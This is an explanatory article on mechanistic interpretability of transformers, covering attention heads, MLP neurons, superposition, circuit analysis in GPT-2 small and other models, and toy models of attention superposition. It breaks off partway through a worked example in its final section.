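# Structure below attention heads and MLP layers in transformers

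## Heads, MLP layers and what could lie below them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained network does this by studying its weights, which stay fixed after training, and its activations, the intermediate numbers that change with the input.

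Explaining a network this way means breaking it into parts, and the transformer's design already provides some, called architectural units. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately, and each layer contains hundreds or thousands of neurons. Most explanations of transformers describe what one or more of these units does, such as one head copying names or another detecting repeated words. But the design doesn't guarantee that training will put exactly one mechanism in each unit.

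### Inside a transformer layer

Much of this research relies on the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave of the architecture. At every token position the model has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for the token, and each head and MLP layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score per vocabulary item (a logit), and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the vector has 768 entries and there are 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by an MLP layer. Since everything enters by addition, the final vector is a sum with one term per unit, and it makes sense to ask what a single head contributed. (A normalisation step before each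 read rescales the vector, which makes the bookkeeping a little less clean.)

A head does two separable things: it decides where to look, and it moves something from there. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The score for looking from position $i$ at position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

In GPT-2 small, $W_Q$ turns $x_i$ into a "query" of 64 numbers, $W_K$ turns $x_j$ into a "key" of 64 numbers, and the score is their dot product. The model divides the scores by a constant and applies a softmax over the current and earlier positions, which gives attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head's output at position $i$ is then

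$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

Here $W_V$ compresses $x_j$ to 64 numbers and $W_O$ expands them to 768 again. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it copies. Both matrices are 768 by 768, but each has rank at most 64 because everything passes through a 64-number bottleneck. With the attention weights fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream, so we can analyze it with ordinary linear algebra.

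An MLP layer offers no such shortcut. It computes

$$a = f(W_{\text{in}}\, x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\, a + b_{\text{out}},$$

where $f$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry of its input separately. Each entry of $a$ is a neuron, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them per layer. A neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its own row of $W_{\text{in}}$, passes the number through $f$, and adds its own column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the stream in proportion. Elhage and colleagues had little success in interpreting neurons and mostly studied models without MLP layers. They called this a major weakness, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

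### Why neurons have a natural basis and heads do not

The function $f$ makes the individual neurons special. ReLU, a common choice for $f$, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate the vector by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The effect of ReLU therefore depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes that the architecture singles out like this a privileged basis.

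The space inside a head has no preferred basis. For any rotation $R$ of the 64-dimensional value space, replacing $W_V$ with $RW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R^\top$ leaves the product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ unchanged. The same is true of queries and keys. A single value coordinate has no particular meaning, because it could be a mixture of all the others in a model that behaves identically. Only the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ therefore describe what the head does.

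By this argument the residual stream's coordinates should be arbitrary too, but in trained models some of them stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them reached extreme values. They then trained a version whose normalisation step treats all directions alike, and rotated all its weights at random. The loss barely changed, so the computation does not depend on the coordinates, even though training makes some of them extreme. They tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update of each weight separately. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, because the effect disappeared in a 12-million-parameter model when plain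 stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam.

### A circuit made of whole heads

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that carry out a task together. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

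They found the circuit by intervening on heads in two ways. Ablation removes a head's contribution. Setting the output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers count on the average output being there, so Wang and colleagues substituted the head's mean output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. That keeps the fact that a name is present and erases which name it is and whether it occurs twice. Patching replaces an activation with its value on a different input. Their version, path patching, confines the swap to one route through the model:

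1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a three-name version, and store every head's output.
2. Run the original again with all heads frozen at their stored values, except the head under study, which gets its value from the three-name sentence.
3. Record what the receiving part (the final logits, say, or another head's query) would now compute.
4. Run the original once more, inserting only that recorded value.

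The fall in logit difference shows how much the head matters through that route alone.

Working back from the output, Wang and colleagues first found heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from zero). These name-mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. When the team passed a name through the heads' OV matrices and then the unembedding, that name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Using path patching into the name movers' queries, the team then found heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and lower the name movers' attention to the first. They depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, one of which makes the correct answer less likely.

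Wang and colleagues also used patching to get initial evidence of what the S-inhibition heads write. By taking the heads' outputs from sentences with the names changed or the order swapped, they separated a signal about *which* name repeats from a signal about *where* it first appeared. The position signal raised or lowered the logit difference by about 2.31 and the token signal by about 0.99, and the two effects were additive, with a mean error of 7%. These signals describe the computation at a finer level than whole heads, but the four heads were patched together, so the result doesn't show whether each head writes both signals or the heads divide them.

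Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They identified eight of these, which they called backup name-mover heads. Most of the copying does not go through them in intact runs. A small effect under ablation therefore does not prove that a head was inactive in the intact model. Wang and colleagues guessed that the model had become robust to damage because it was trained with dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

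Tests of the whole circuit gave mixed results. The model kept 87% of its logit difference when Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit. In a stricter test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The two responded alike when the removed heads were random sets or whole classes, but a search for bad cases found sets where they differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the full model's original logit difference. The circuit also contains only heads. The MLP layers were left running throughout, and the model could not do the task once all the MLP layers after the first were removed.

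### Features and superposition

Wang and colleagues noted that their circuit is coarser than a circuit made of features. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents a property of the input, such as "this noun is plural", and has a role in the model's computation. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated jobs instead of each representing one feature. Researchers also apply the word to heads.

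A leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Suppose three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. When several features are active together, they distort each other's readings, so the scheme works better when features are rare. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks adopt such arrangements once the features are sparse enough. They cautioned that it is "very unclear" how far this carries over to real networks. If it does, features may not line up with neurons even when there is a privileged basis.

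### Taking one matrix apart

Singular value decomposition is the textbook way to split a matrix. It writes any matrix as a sum

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each term is a rank-one part, or singular direction. It measures how much of the input lies along the reading vector $v_k$, multiplies that amount by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along $u_k$. The reading vectors are orthogonal to one another, and so are the writing vectors.

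Suppose a hypothetical head has $W_{OV} = 3\,u_1v_1^\top + 1\,u_2v_2^\top$. Let $v_1$ detect "this noun is plural" and $u_1$ make plural verbs more likely, while $v_2$ detects "a quotation is open" and $u_2$ makes a closing quotation mark more likely. The head attends fully to one token, whose residual stream has 1 unit along $v_1$ and 6 along $v_2$, so it writes $3u_1 + 6u_2$. Setting the head's output to zero removes both terms, and an experimenter who scores only verb agreement will find that the head matters for agreement but miss its effect on quotation marks. Masking the first direction (multiplying its singular value by zero) removes only the agreement term and leaves $6u_2$. The second direction contributed more despite its smaller singular value because the input lay mostly along $v_2$, so a direction's singular value $\sigma_k$ is a poor guide to its importance on a given text.

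The example is easy to decompose because its two jobs use perpendicular directions and have different singular values. If the singular values were equal, any rotation of the pair would give an equally valid decomposition. If the two jobs had overlapping reading vectors, the decomposition would return perpendicular mixtures of those vectors.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, turned this kind of masking into a search. They give every singular direction of every head and MLP matrix a mask between 0 and 1, and train the masks to be as small as possible while the model's predictions stay put. To measure how far predictions have moved they use the KL divergence,

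$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

where $p$ is the original model's distribution over next tokens and $q$ the masked model's. It is zero when the two are identical. If the original gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the masked model gives them 50% each, it is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Unlike the logit difference, it takes in every token in the vocabulary.

### What "below the unit" can mean

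In one sense of looking below the unit, the mechanism is *a direction inside a single unit*. Masking one singular direction of one head is an example, because it treats the head as containing smaller parts.

A mechanism may also be *a computation spread over several units*. If three heads each supply a third of the attention to the previous token, no single head, or part of one, contains the whole behaviour. This is called distributed attention computation. Attention superposition is a stronger condition, in which a layer spreads a set of attention behaviours over a smaller number of heads. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly built a toy example in *Further investigation of attention superposition*. They defined five "attentional features", each of which a single head could handle, and trained a model with fewer than five heads to reproduce them.

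Another option is to ignore unit boundaries from the start and look for *a piece of the weights*. In a 12-head layer, one can stack the heads' value matrices into a single tall matrix with 64 rows per head. A rank-one piece of that matrix has one reading vector and one long writing vector. The writing vector can span the rows of several heads, so the piece can feed the same information to each of them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) train such pieces, which they call parameter subcomponents. The pieces sum approximately to the original matrix and, unlike in singular value decomposition, there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

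Evidence for one of these readings is not evidence for the others. For example, a direction in one head may respond to a single, clear property but be only part of a mechanism spread across five heads.

### Whether to go finer

One reason to look for structure below whole heads and layers is that a single head may do several jobs. Ablating such a head disrupts all of them together, so *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that the experiment can show that the head is important but not what it is for. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes more generally that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, heads or layers, since both neurons and heads turn out to be polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues also pointed out in 2021 that many useful jobs are small compared with a head, which has a whole attention pattern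 and dozens of dimensions to copy. For example, noticing whether a text is in the past tense needs very little bandwidth, so a model that gave a full head to it would waste most of the head's capacity.

The search for smaller units in MLP layers began to produce results in 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. An SAE is a network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. The dictionary gave them many features that were easier to interpret than the neurons.

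Units that already exist in the architecture are still convenient, however. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which anyone can list, ablate and compare across studies. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey, agrees that heads are almost always polysemantic but cites as advantages that they are few and often capture sophisticated relations between tokens. A learned dictionary, by contrast, reconstructs activations imperfectly and leaves an error term that nobody can interpret. A larger dictionary also tends to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is known as feature splitting.

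*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for stopping at neurons. The researchers traced how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects in sentences like "The athlete that the managers like…". Earlier work had compared SAE features with the *output* of the MLP layer, which sits in the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons just after the nonlinearity, and their circuits were about a hundred times smaller than with MLP outputs. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAE features. The model behaved almost normally when all but about 200 neurons were held at their average activations, and its preference for the right verb almost disappeared without those 200.

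This is a strong reply to the claim that neurons are hopeless as parts, and it makes the older comparisons less damaging. It is weaker support for treating a neuron as one mechanism, because the main test used four sentence templates, and a neuron that serves agreement there may do unrelated work on other text. The result also depends heavily on the privileged basis, which heads lack. Someone who finds a whole head too coarse therefore has to choose a criterion for dividing it, such as perpendicular directions, sparsity or safe ablation, and different criteria can divide the same head differently.

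## Heads with several jobs and jobs shared by heads

Wang and colleagues worked out what 26 heads of GPT-2 small do on one family of sentences. Their work doesn't show what the same heads do on other text, or whether other behaviours divide as neatly among heads. Researchers have since observed trained models on much broader samples of text and found heads that seem to do several unrelated things, as well as behaviours that several heads seem to produce together.

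### Heads that do several things

The widest survey comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, who inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. In each layer they took the outputs of the 12 heads before the matrix $W_O$ expands them, laid them end to end to get 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, and trained an SAE to rebuild this vector from a few active features. Each feature has a direction $d_i$ with 768 entries, which splits into 12 slices of 64, one per head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is the length of that head's slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

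$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}.$$

For example, if the slice for head 3 has length 0.9 and the other eleven lengths add up to 0.3, head 3 gets 75% of the feature.

For each head, the team read the passages that most strongly activated the ten features with the highest share. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. In the other 130, at least one feature did not fit, so the team estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks. Eight of those 130 had only one or two features that did not fit, and counting them as single-task heads lowers the estimate to about 85%.

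Kissane and colleagues call their 90% figure a lower bound, because a head with ten related features may have other jobs further down the list. But they also acknowledge that the figure could be too high, since an SAE can learn misleading features and the reader may miss what ten features have in common. The 90% is therefore a rough estimate of how many heads look mixed when described by SAE features, and it depends on how broadly one defines a task.

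To check that the head's several jobs were not an artifact of the SAE, the team tested head 10.2 without it. The head's top features suggested two tasks: copying a digit from earlier in the text (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and predicting the random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. The team built a synthetic dataset for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating 10.2 had the largest effect on the loss, the model's prediction error, on both datasets. This is good evidence that the head matters for two different tasks, but the test covers only one head, and ablating the whole head cannot show whether the tasks use separate parts of its weights.

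Kissane and colleagues cite earlier work by Janiak and colleagues (2023), who described a polysemantic head (one with several jobs) in a four-layer transformer. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2023) for the claim that heads are often polysemantic. Gould and colleagues studied successor heads, which predict the next item in sequences such as numbers or dates.

A newer and cleaner example comes from *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for browsing attention heads and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, where the researchers work. Earlier research had found an early-layer head that helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one newline to a previous one. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues saw that the same head also attends between the two tokens of a year like 1776, from "776" to "1", and between the pieces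 of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

To check whether these behaviours are one operation inside the head or several, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it wrote most strongly. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors, with few examples outside them. The team treats this analysis as a way to generate hypotheses, since directions with high variance need not affect attention. Even so, the clusters and the readable token patterns together make a good case that the head has three jobs.

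The team had identified the head's three jobs but still did not have a full description of any of them. When they varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. This cutoff was not apparent from the examples, and the tokenizer splits every year up to 1999 in the same way.

Luger and colleagues also point out that a head, unlike a neuron, can do several jobs without superposition. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so later layers need other neurons' outputs to distinguish its meanings. A head can write along many directions, such as one for years and another for newlines, so later layers can distinguish its jobs from its output alone. The team has not determined whether the line-width head works this way.

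A head can even make two contributions to a single prediction. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b completes sentences like "The Colosseum is in the country of". They passed each source token's share of a head's output through the unembedding separately and measured its effect on the logits. Some heads, which the paper calls mixed heads, attend to both the subject ("Colosseum") and the relation ("country of"). From the subject tokens, these heads mainly raise the logit of the right answer, "Italy", and from the relation tokens they raise the logits of many countries. The separation isn't complete, because earlier layers have moved some information about the subject to the relation tokens. The same OV matrix produces both contributions, so the method splits the head's output without splitting its weights.

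### Jobs that several heads share

Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find shared jobs because, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* notes, one head can compensate for the loss of another that does the same thing.

The SAE features of Kissane and colleagues can reveal sharing more directly, since each can combine the outputs of every head in its layer. In a two-layer model, they studied a feature that is active inside questions starting with "Which" and mainly makes a question mark more likely. Three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the variation in its activity, and together the heads carried information forward from the word "Which". For another feature in the same layer, a single head accounted for 94% of the variation. The survey of GPT-2 small could not show how common sharing is in that model, because it ranked features by how much they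 depend on a single head.

Heads also combine in factual recall, but more loosely. Chughtai and colleagues found that some heads read only the subject and others only the relation, and that their contributions add up with those of mixed heads and MLP layers. Most of these parts could not reliably give the answer alone. Some subject heads even retrieve irrelevant facts, such as "basketball" when the answer should be Michael Jordan's country. But many of these heads have a describable job of their own, so factual recall combines different jobs rather than spreading one attention behaviour over several heads.

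Anthropic's interpretability team looked for that second kind of sharing in an 18-layer language model and reported its progress in April 2025. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. Their main tool was the multitoken transcoder. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to reproduce what an MLP layer computes from its input, and the multitoken version can also move information between positions. If $a_f(x_j)$ is the activity of feature $f$ at position $j$, the output at position $i$ is roughly

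$$y_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_j \Big( \sum_h \lambda_{f,h}\, A^{(h)}_{ij} \Big)\, a_f(x_j).$$

Here $A^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight of head $h$ in the original model, and $d_f$ is the direction that feature $f$ writes. The numbers $\lambda_{f,h}$, called head loadings, determine how much feature $f$ uses each head's attention pattern. A feature can therefore use one head's pattern, add several together or subtract one from another. Among the transcoder's 100,000 features, those for induction (completing a repeated sequence) relied mainly on the model's known induction heads, and many of these features had nearly identical loadings.

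To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which every feature had to use exactly one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features were harder to interpret and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. The team called these results a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

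A restricted model usually does somewhat worse than a flexible one, but a factor of two to four is a large gap. It suggests that combinations of heads describe the layer better than single heads do, as we would expect if attention computation is distributed across heads. Attention superposition would also require more behaviours than heads, which the experiment did not show. Toy models do have more behaviours than heads, but only because their designers set them up that way.

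Jermyn and colleagues then asked whether attention representations span layers. They trained one SAE on the value vectors of the heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both layers. The joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined, at the same error. The team took this as significant evidence for representations that span layers.

Another possible explanation is that both layers read from the same residual stream, so a lasting property such as "this text is computer code" could appear in the value vectors of both. A joint SAE would need only one feature for that property, while two separate SAEs would need one each, even if the heads in the two layers used the information for unrelated purposes. The team also chose these two layers because they had the clearest induction heads, so the layers may have more in common than a typical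 pair.

Jermyn and colleagues looked for two distinct populations of attention behaviours, those that use few OV dimensions and those that use many, but did not find them. A skip-trigram, in which an earlier token and the current token together make a particular next token more likely, needs only one OV dimension, while copying arbitrary content needs many. In the transcoder each feature moves one dimension, so a behaviour with many dimensions should show up as a large cluster of features with the same head loadings. Grouping the features by their loadings gave a smooth range of cluster sizes, with many small clusters and progressively fewer large ones. The two-layer SAE gave a similar result. So there seems to be no preferred number of OV dimensions, and no natural size at which to cut a head's output into pieces.

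The multitoken transcoder uses the original model's attention patterns, so it cannot explain why heads attend where they do. The researchers tried to rebuild the patterns from pairs of features, with one direction on the query side and one on the key side, but had trouble matching the originals with a reasonable number of active pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more did not help. The researchers suspect that pairs of single directions are too simple for the task.

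By the end of the 2025 update, the team was more confident that attention superposition exists, both across heads and across layers. A year later, Luger and colleagues, who include several of the same people, were more cautious. They still suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads, but write that they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". A convincing example would be a behaviour that makes no sense in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. Heads that cooperate but are each interpretable on their own do not qualify. The two positions are compatible because the 2025 evidence consists mostly of reconstruction scores over thousands of features, but attention superposition in language models is still a hypothesis.

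### The case for keeping heads and neurons

Induction heads are the best-known candidates for single-purpose heads. When a text contains A B and then A again, an induction head attends from the second A to the B and makes B more likely to come next. Christopher Olah, one of the researchers behind *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, argued in an online discussion that most of these heads are at least primarily induction heads. He considers previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, an even clearer case. He says his evidence comes from informally looking at what the heads do on many random pieces of text.

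Olah's argument allows heads to have more than one job. He expects a model with enough capacity to give its most important attention behaviours their own heads, while less important ones share. A head with one dominant job is still useful for tracing a circuit, because its other jobs will interfere only mildly. He contrasts this with a part that mostly does something else on ordinary text, a problem he met when studying how language models do arithmetic. Clear patterns appeared when he looked only at arithmetic expressions, but on the full training data the same parts were doing other things, often as their main activity.

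Later findings mostly refine the description of induction heads. GPT-2 small has two of them in layer 5, which seemed redundant. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.5 works after a single repeated token, while head 5.1 mostly needs at least two. When they replaced the earlier of two repeated tokens with a random one, 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43. Saanum (2025) reports that some induction heads attend to the most recent earlier match and others to the first. *Some common confusion about induction heads* calls the induction mechanism the best short description of these heads, but notes that they use many other paths through the model whose function is unclear.

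A correct label for a head can also leave out part of the mechanism. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues had found a signal about where the repeated name first appeared, but not exactly what it encoded. Kissane and colleagues ablated the SAE features of layer 5 one at a time and found three that mattered, all of which seemed to encode whether the repeated name had come before or after "and". They tested this without the SAE by patching in attention outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference kept 93% of its size when they changed the names and added filler text but left the repeated name on the same side of "and", compared with 43% when they changed only "and" to "alongside". This finer description did not extend to the whole circuit, because the SAEs for layer 0 and the later layers reconstructed the activations too poorly.

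The defence of neurons relies on better measurements. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons control verb agreement. They also traced how a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions, and sorted these into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of just one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

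Arora and colleagues conclude that researchers should learn all they can from neurons before turning to learned dictionaries. That is sensible advice for MLP layers, but neurons may be good building blocks even if each one isn't a mechanism. In the Dallas example, the steps belong to groups of neurons that people selected from a much longer list. The researchers also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs principled ways to group them.

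### Several jobs or one abstract job

Olah distinguishes between a neuron that has several jobs and one whose single job has been described wrongly, a distinction that applies to all evidence of this kind. If a neuron described as a golden retriever detector turns out to respond to floppy ears on several breeds of dog, it had one job all along, which the researcher misdescribed.

The 90% estimate has the same problem. All ten top features of head 5.10 in GPT-2 small respond to the topic of the text and make related words more likely. Kissane and colleagues counted the head as having several jobs because some of the topics are unrelated, but they note that one could call it a general context head. The number of features doesn't show how many jobs a head has either, because an SAE can represent applications of one rule as hundreds of separate features. In their two-layer model, one induction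 head was the main source of 586 features, and at least 450 of these behaved like induction for a particular token. For example, one feature predicts "board" when "black" appears again after an earlier "blackboard".

Luger and colleagues looked for a way past this difficulty in the head's weights. They studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer and copies its label. On ordinary text, none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud with no clusters. The team therefore broke the attention score into pairs of features. If the residual stream is approximately $\sum_a \alpha_a f_a$ at the attending position and $\sum_b \beta_b g_b$ at the attended one, then

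$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_{a,b} \alpha_a \beta_b \; f_a^\top W_{QK}\, g_b,$$

and each term gives the contribution of one pair.

The pairs that mattered were different for multiple-choice questions, sentiment labels and dialogue, but they followed a pattern in which one feature marked some content as relevant and the other indicated that the model was about to use such content. Luger and colleagues then passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights to see which other features ended up close to it, and found features for other kinds of relevant content. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head maps them to similar keys, so it seems to treat them as the same thing. In the line-width head, by contrast, a year feature's strongest connections were all with other year features.

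This is better evidence than a list of examples, because it shows which differences the head ignores. The team's best guess is that the head has one abstract job, but they checked only a handful of cases and lack a description precise enough to test on every example. A phrase like "finds the relevant content" could cover several mechanisms.

The visible text can be misleading about what a head does. Luger and colleagues tested another head on 185 sentences they wrote, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one does not. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. On ordinary text the same head did things that seemed unrelated, such as attending from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". But the passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position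 of that "a". When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Judged by the tokens alone, this behavior would look like a second job, but it fits the same rule about places that do not belong together. Other examples did not clearly fit, so the rule is probably only part of what the head does.

Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test for the line-width head. They would look for the weights of three new heads, each carrying out one of the three behaviours, and check that together these heads reproduce the original head's output. They have not yet run the test.

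## Toy models and models trained to be sparse

Nobody has a list of all the attention behaviours in a language model, so it is hard to show that they outnumber its heads. In a toy model, the researcher designs the task and can check how training divides it among the heads. Other experiments instead train a transformer under a constraint that discourages spreading a computation across its parts, then test whether its mechanisms become easier to find.

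### The skip-trigram model and its correction

The first toy example of attention superposition appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). The team trained a small attention model on skip-trigrams that all began with the same token, such as "if 0 came earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4" and "if 0 came earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". A head that attends to the 0 writes the same vector, $W_{OV}x_0$, whatever the current token is. The attention weight can scale this vector, but it cannot make a vector that promotes 4 promote 5 instead. The team called such skip-trigrams OV-incoherent. They reasoned that the model had to split the task across several heads, and interpreted the result as superposition.

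At that point the team did not know what algorithm the model had learned. They worked it out two months later from a simpler model with two heads, and described it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023):

1. The first head always attends to the current token and raises the logit of its partner, so it predicts 4 from 1 and 5 from 2.
2. The second head attends to the 0 if there is one, and writes nothing.
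3. If there is no 0, the second head attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output.

When a 0 is present, only the first head's output remains, and it is correct. Otherwise the two outputs cancel and the prediction is uniform. A copying head and a negative copying head can therefore handle a large number of these skip-trigrams with zero loss.

The model had seemed to pack many behaviours into few heads because the researchers counted each skip-trigram as a behaviour. The algorithm has only two parts, one for each head, so it doesn't meet the strict definition of attention superposition. Anthropic wrote that they were no longer certain the label fitted. (*Gated Attention Blocks*, a later attempt to remove head superposition, still uses OV-incoherent skip-trigrams as its example.)

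Trained models didn't separate the two parts cleanly. Instead, each head handled a share of the skip-trigrams, so any one head would look like a messy collection of rules, even though the model had as many heads as the algorithm needs. Messy heads are therefore weak evidence that a model has too few heads.

### A lookup that two heads share

A later toy model reversed the constraint. The current token was always 0, and the answer depended on which two of the tokens 1 to 4 had come earlier, in either order. In this case, called OV-coherent, what a head should copy from one token depends on another token, which the head may not be attending to.

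A one-layer model with two heads solved the task perfectly. Each head learned a ranking of the four tokens and attended to the highest-ranked one present. In one trained model, the first head's ranking was 2, 3, 4, 1 and the second's was 1, 4, 3, 2. If the sequence contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to the 3, which means there is no 2, so it favors the answers to the pairs (3,3), (3,4) and (3,1). The second head attends to the 4, which means there is no 1, so it favors the answers to (4,4), (4,3) and (4,2). The answer to (3,4) is the only one that both heads favor.

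This is a clear case of distributed attention computation, because neither head determines the answer alone. But it is one behaviour spread over two heads, so it isn't attention superposition. A single head can do the whole task if it has at least four dimensions. The trained model with this ranking scheme had five per head, so the computation didn't need to be spread over two heads.

### Five behaviours in two heads

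The toy model by Jermyn, Olah and Conerly, published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), comes closest to the strict definition. They generated fixed random OV matrices $W^{(1)},\dots,W^{(5)}$ for five heads. For every sample, they drew random residual-stream vectors $x_q$ and a random attention pattern $A^{(i)}$ for each head. The patterns and OV matrices were mostly zeros. The target was the five heads' combined output, passed through a ReLU.

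The model had only two heads. It learned five pairs of numbers $m_1,\dots,m_5$, one for each original head, and used them to mix the five patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two. Multiplying this out gives the output at position $p$ before the ReLU:

$$\sum_{i,j} \left(m_i^\top m_j\right) \sum_q A^{(i)}_{pq}\, W^{(j)} x_q.$$

The target requires the terms with $i=j$. The others are errors, in which the OV matrix of one head acts on the tokens that another head attends to. Removing all the errors would take five perpendicular directions, and a plane has only two. But if the patterns and matrices are sparse, most of the error terms are small or zero on any given input, so the total error is tolerable.

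When the team plotted the five learned pairs as points in the plane, their arrangement strongly resembled those that Elhage, Hume and colleagues had found for features in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Sparse OV matrices were important, since the team usually saw no signs of superposition when the matrices were dense.

The two heads in this toy model do implement five behaviours, but the experiment supplied the five attention patterns, so the model only had to mix them. A real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys and pass it through a softmax, which rules out the negative attention weights that a mixture can contain. The experiment therefore shows that superposition is a good solution once the patterns exist, but not that a normal attention layer can learn to produce them.

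### Three tasks in two heads

Chughtai and colleagues give a worked example of how a softmax attention layer might do it. Suppose two heads, X and Y, have to retrieve three kinds of fact, and the context determines which one is needed. Write A, B and C for one unit of logit on the answer to each task. Whenever the heads are active, they write

$$X = A + 2B - 2C, \qquad Y = A - 2B + 2C.$$

Head X is active in contexts A and B, and head Y in contexts A and C.

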